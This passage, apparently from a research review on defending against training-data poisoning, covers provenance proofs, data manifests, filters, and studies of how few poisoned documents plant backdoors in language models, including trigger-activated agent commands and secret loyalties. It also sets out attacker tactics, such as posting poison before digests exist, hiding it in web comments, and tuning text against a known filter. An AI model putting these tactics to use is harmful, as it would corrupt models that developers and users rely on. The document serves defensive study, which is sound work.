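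In principle, this is the strongest answer to the outsider's question. A step that used a chat log would have no valid proof, because the chat is not in the tree, and a missing step would break the chain from the first weights to the last. But the chain begins with the base model, so the proof does not cover what that model learned in pretraining.

Akgül and colleagues report that producing the proofs takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, while checking the final one takes less than 0.2 seconds. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps of 64 examples each, so proving the steps one after another would take between 15 and 27 hours. The model also has to use simplified arithmetic because proof systems work with whole numbers, and this raised its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

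This speed is too slow for pretraining. Each step covers at most 131,000 tokens, so 1 trillion tokens would need 7.6 million steps and at least four years of proving on one such system. Many systems could share the work, but the estimate also assumes that only the small LoRA matrices change, whereas pretraining changes every weight. It would be sensible to treat the timings with caution until somebody else reproduces the results, because the paper contains long passages on Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, which have little to do with its subject.

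Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid most of this effort by not proving the training steps. In their main example, a hospital signs a description of its dataset, including a root digest. A company fine-tunes a model on the data, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and multiplies the differences by a list of pseudo-random numbers derived from secret values tied to the signed description. The company then proves, without revealing the weights, that the signature is valid and the multiplication is correct. Namazi and colleagues report proofs in under a second.

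Namazi and colleagues say this guarantees that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the hospital's data, but it is hard to see why. Suppose the weight differences are (2, −1) and the pseudo-random numbers are (3, 5). The result is 6 − 5 = 1. If the company had trained on other data and got the differences (4, 2), the result would be 12 + 10 = 22. Both multiplications are correct, and the verifier has no expected value to compare them with. As they describe the protocol, a company that holds the signed description could apparently train on anything and still produce a valid proof. At most, the proof ties a particular set of weights to a signed description. The scheme also assumes that the authority that signs the descriptions is honest.

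No published work has tested any of these methods on the pretraining of a large model. For now, outsiders who want assurance about such a run have to rely mostly on the developer's records and on people allowed to inspect them.

### Davidson's case for tracking everything

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks such records could be decisive. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which he presents as a rough research note, he considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it works for a particular person or state while appearing to serve everyone. He expects this to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

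He describes three levels of security:

| | Audits the finished model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan B, an attacker with access to the cluster can feed the model any text, and the defenders can examine only the finished model. If the bad behaviour appears only after a secret password, they would have to guess the password or find signs of it inside the network. Davidson expects Plan B won't be enough in the end.

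Tracking makes poisoning harder because the attacker has to place the poison in data that the company records, where a filter may remove it before training. If the filter misses it, the text stays on record, so auditors who notice something odd in the model can search for its source and test the model on the most suspicious passages. The attacker therefore needs text that has the intended effect but looks innocent both to a filter and to a later investigator with a specific suspicion. Davidson thinks this may be possible, for example for someone who can study the half-trained model and design harmless-looking text to suit it. He suggests treating data produced in the middle of a run with extra caution.

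He suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. He gives no evidence for this, and companies publish too little about their internal controls for an outsider to check. But he thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI systems will have sped up the engineering. He considers Plan B more likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He therefore recommends putting about 55% of additional research effort into defences for Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

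Forethought says little about the resources tracking would require, apart from the time needed to build the infrastructure. For pretraining, the log takes little storage (42 GB for the example corpus), and a company that trains such models could easily afford to keep a copy of the 5 TB of text.

The later stages of training are harder to track. In reinforcement learning, the model produces text, a program or another model scores it, and the scores are used to update the model, so a manifest can't list the text in advance. The developer can log the text as it appears, but must also track the tasks, the scoring programs and the models that act as judges, since an attacker could tamper with any of them. Teams change these parts constantly, so requiring a second approval for each change would be as hard as it is for filters.

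A complete archive is also a liability. It may contain personal data or text that a court has ordered the developer to delete, and it would be valuable to a thief or to the other side in a copyright case. Keeping only digests avoids part of this problem, but it prevents auditors from searching the text for the source of a strange behaviour, one of the main reasons for tracking the data.

Making the log tamper-proof probably accounts for most of the expense. An ordinary log protects against accidents and careless colleagues. To protect against an administrator of the training cluster, a company needs write-once storage and a trustworthy way to record what enters each GPU. Attested hardware might provide that, but someone still has to show that it works across thousands of machines. A company can start with an ordinary log now, since that would have caught the repeated shard and the chat logs.

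## Poisoned data that passes both checks

Suppose an attacker posts 250 poisoned documents on public web pages, and a crawler collects them before anyone records a digest. The manifest then lists all 250. The completeness check passes because no listed document is missing, and the integrity check passes because none has changed since the digests were recorded. Both results are correct, as they were for the poisoned text in shard-03388.

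Hashes do catch the same 250 documents if an insider writes them over existing ones in storage. If the insider scattered them at random over the example corpus, they would land in about 247 different shards, and every one of those shards would fail its digest check. The check requires a sound manifest, so the result depends on when the attacker acts and which digest the developer compares against. The table assumes that the attacker doesn't change the number or size of the documents.

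| When the attacker acts | Completeness check | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone records a digest, for example by editing a wiki just before a snapshot | Passes | Passes |
| After the publisher records a digest but before the download, for example by buying an expired domain | Passes | Fails against the publisher's digest, passes against one computed on arrival |
| After the developer records a digest | Passes | Fails |
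| After the developer records a digest, with write access to the manifest too | Passes | Passes, unless a signature or protected copy exposes the new manifest |

A developer can record a page's digest only after the text exists, so an attacker who writes the page always acts before there is a digest to check against.

### How few documents are enough

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. To reach that share in the example corpus, an attacker would have to plant a million documents.

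In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

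A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the text a model wrote by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the effect stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, and that this offsets the additional clean text.

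The same pattern held for two other behaviours. In one experiment, researchers resumed the training of the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They tested harmful answers only in fine-tuning because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't refuse such requests.

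The example corpus has nearly four times as many tokens as the largest of these training runs, so applying the figure of 250 to it is an extrapolation, though a fairly modest one.

### What survives further training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor matters much less if this later training removes it.

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They then simulated safety training by showing the model German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the same backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%.

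This test probably overstates how well the defence works, because it trained the models directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether the backdoor persists through realistic safety training or shown a successful attack from start to finish. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. They found that a small amount of text can plant a simple backdoor during training, which doesn't establish that 250 web pages can corrupt a finished commercial model.

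*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) makes much the same objection. It points out that the models produced gibberish and did not steal data, and that the largest was far smaller than today's leading models. It accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command the attacker had chosen. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

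When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. For the smallest model, the latter figure was 13.1%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who tested only their abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

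Judging by the document counts for the lower rates, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. The attack was far weaker with fewer documents. With 250, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size tested. In a single training run with 2,500, the largest model responded to the other kind of trigger on 1.4% of prompts.

It isn't clear whether the success rate for this harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a different amount of clean text. Each figure comes from a single run, and results elsewhere in the study varied widely between repeated runs.

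*SilentCall* (2026) reports clearer evidence from fine-tuning. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The poisoned examples were meant to make an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples didn't change this, and 750 poisoned examples could fail even when they made up 49% of the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it also suggests that the number needed depends on the behaviour. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss gave no warning of a successful attack.

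Researchers also disagree about whether larger models retain poison better. Hu and colleagues found that they do. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over a rival, found the opposite after fine-tuning. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison in 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but only 2.6 afterwards. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect. The results may conflict because learning a mild preference is quite different from learning a fixed response to a trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, so size alone may not predict it.

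Developers can reasonably assume that an attacker needs about 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor. A complicated backdoor that has to survive later training would probably take more. But it would be unwise to rely on a defence that works only if the attacker needs a million documents.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

In the example corpus, 250 documents are 0.000025% of the total. If reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, their chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

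1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.25%

| Poisoned documents | Share of the corpus | Chance that a review of 10,000 includes one | Review needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.000025% | 0.25% | 11.9 million |
| 2,500 | 0.00025% | 2.5% | 1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |

Reading 11.9 million documents at one minute each would take about 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work. The reviewers would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is random gibberish but hard if it is a paragraph recommending one car maker over another, because millions of other paragraphs look similar.

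### No tolerance for mismatches

Large data systems often accept a small error rate. A developer might decide that a corpus passes if at least 99.99% of its documents match their digests. In the example corpus, that rule accepts up to 100,000 mismatched documents, 400 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Someone who could alter documents in storage could therefore change far more than they needed to, and the corpus would still pass even though the hashes had detected every change.

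The same problem arises with whole shards. One shard in 10,000 is 0.01% of the corpus, so a rule that permits a single bad shard permits 100,000 bad documents. Tightening the limit to one document in a million would still permit 1,000.

The developer should therefore reject every item that fails its digest check, then fetch it again or leave it out. A small, recorded loss is nearly always better than a possible poisoning. A tolerance makes more sense for missing data, because losing a random 0.01% of the documents does very little harm.

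This rule has little downside when the files come from a reliable archive, because mismatches not caused by tampering are much rarer there than in lists of web addresses.

### Content filters

Catching text that was harmful from the start takes a content filter, which scores each document and removes those that look suspicious. If it catches a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs *k* survivors must place, on average,

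*k* / (1 − *r*)

For 250 survivors, this gives:

| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must place |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 |

A very good filter therefore turns a weekend's work into a large campaign and gives the developer a chance to notice it. If an attacker places 250,000 documents, the 99.9% filter catches about 249,750 of them. If many similar rejected pages suddenly appear in the removal log, the developer can search the accepted text for anything that resembles them. The developer loses this evidence if the filter deletes documents without recording them.

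The evidence is easy to miss, though, because filters also reject harmless text. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of clean documents, it discards about 10 million of them. Only about 2.4% of the rejected documents would be poisoned, or 0.0025% if the attacker had placed just 250. To find a pattern, the developer would need to group the rejected documents by wording, source and date, because there would be too many to read one by one.

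The 99.9% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because developers measure a filter's catch rate on poison they already know about. An attacker who can run the same filter beforehand will post only text that passes, and then nearly every copy may survive. An estimate that gives each document an independent 0.1% chance of getting through would be badly wrong in that case. In experiments, some poisoned data has evaded content inspection even when the inspector knew how the attack worked.

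### What ordinary filters do to poison

Most filters in real pipelines are designed to catch spam, the wrong language or poor writing, not poison. Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets past them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of pages from a Common Crawl release, then ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, the open corpus behind Olmo 3.

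| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The filters rejected 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. They also rejected 92.8% of pages with their natural comments, and the researchers didn't consider the difference significant. A filter that judges whole pages will tend to accept a bad comment below a good article.

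At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for some uncertainty. But only 3.4% of those pages take comments, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. The 0.13% estimate covers one pipeline, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show.

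Whether poisoned text gets into the training data depends heavily on how it was added to the page. Poison in automated advertisements had almost no chance, because the crawler doesn't save the advertisement's text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

They suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of the same page from different dates. For the last of these, the developer can store separate hashes of a page's article and its comments, then check them against a later crawl to see whether only the comments have changed. A change doesn't prove an attack, since people often comment on old articles, but the filter can then examine those comments more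 closely.

### An estimate for a run of 100 trillion tokens

Banerjee and Aarne use a similar calculation to argue that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They take 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each as sufficient, which makes about 287,000 tokens. With a filter that catches 99.9%, the attacker must place 1,000 times as much:

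287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data

With a 99% filter, 29 million tokens would be enough. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on several assumptions.

Document length matters least. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the total from 287 million to 420 million tokens, still a tiny share at 0.00042%.

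A much more important question is whether 250 documents would be enough for a model of this size, which would have about 385 times as many parameters as the largest one in the 2025 experiments. Suppose the attacker instead needed poison to make up 0.1% of the training tokens. Then 100 billion poisoned tokens would have to survive the filter, so the attacker would have to place 100 trillion, as many as in the entire training set, which would make the attack practically impossible. Whether filtering can work at this scale therefore depends largely on whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. The experiments support a fixed number mainly for simple behaviours in fairly small models.

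A middle case is more likely for a harder behaviour. If 2,500 documents had to survive, the attacker would need to place 2.5 million, containing about 2.9 billion tokens. A government with a network of websites could do this, but it would be much harder to hide.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the estimate also assumes the filter never removes clean text. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% would delete a trillion tokens, the size of the whole example corpus. Developers will accept some such losses, but raising the catch rate usually increases them.

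The estimate is a reason not to trust a filter just because it catches 99.9% of test cases, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what an attack on such a model would take. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them. Checking commands may be the better approach for agents, but it doesn't help against a model that gives biased advice.

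### What the manifest is still good for

A manifest can't reveal the poison, but it becomes valuable once someone else does. Suppose researchers report that an online forum carried poisoned posts in the spring of 2026. The developer of the example corpus could proceed like this:

1. Search the document manifest for the forum's address and the dates. This finds 400 documents in 392 shards.
2. Look these up in the removal lists. Filters had already rejected 150, so 250 reached training.
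3. Search the sample logs of every training run for the digests of those 250. Two of the company's five models read them.
4. Delete the documents, enter them in the removal record and sign a new manifest.

Without these records, the developer would have to assume that all five models might have been trained on the posts. To rule any of them out, the manifest must include the source and date of each document. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and time of collection for web text, and which model wrote the text if it was written by a model. If one of the two affected models later produced training text for a successor, the developer could use that last field to find every document it wrote.

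Deleting the documents protects future models but doesn't repair the two already trained on them. Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help much either. If 250 documents are scattered at random over 250,000 training steps, the first one appears at around step 1,000 on average, so the last clean checkpoint covers less than 1% of the run. The developer could instead continue training on clean text, which weakened the backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The recovered documents probably contain the trigger, so the developer can use it to test whether the backdoor still works.

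When a model behaves badly and nobody knows the source, the records can narrow the search. If every shard matched its signed manifest during the run, and the sample log contains no unlisted data, the poison was almost certainly in the listed text before the baseline. Investigators can then focus on sources that outsiders could write to, rather than on the storage system.

Comparing models may narrow the search further. Suppose a model trained in June behaves well, one trained in September doesn't, and the later corpus contains 30 million new documents. It makes sense to search those first, since they are only 3% of the total. But the older text may also contain poisoned documents, even though the June model behaved well. There may have been 200 of them, too few to have an effect until the new crawl added another 100. When the number of poisoned documents is near the threshold for an effect,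 two runs on the same data can also turn out differently, as *SilentCall* found.

Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of search as an open research problem but think it is more manageable than filtering for every possible poison, because investigators know what behaviour they want to explain. Digests match only exact copies, so investigators also have to search the documents themselves for similar wording.

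### The report about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening, and give one example. By their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on them, and the planted text let users get around the model's safety rules.

Banerjee and Aarne cite a single source for this, a post called *Poison in the Pipeline* by Figueroa and Pliny. The account therefore comes from the person who claims to have carried out the attack, with no independent confirmation cited. It may be true, but Banerjee and Aarne state it with more confidence than this source can support.

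To confirm it, an investigator would first have to show that R1's training data included the repositories. Outsiders can't inspect that data because DeepSeek published only the model's weights. With a published root digest and a proof for the file, anyone could check whether the exact text was in the corpus. The text must also have been online before DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025 to have influenced that version.

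Even proof that DeepSeek trained on the text wouldn't show that the text caused the behaviour. People regularly get language models to break their rules with prompts the models have never seen, so the planted phrases might have worked without any poisoning. Souly and colleagues tested their own backdoors with phrases similar but not identical to the trigger. A similar test on R1 could compare the planted phrases with equally manipulative ones that never appeared in the repositories. If only the planted ones worked, poisoning would be a much better explanation. The tester would have to switch off web search so that the model couldn't find the text online during the conversation.

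The story is plausible, since code repositories are a common source of training data and anyone can add to them. But for now it is best treated as unconfirmed, and it is weak evidence that attackers have already poisoned a major model through its pretraining data.
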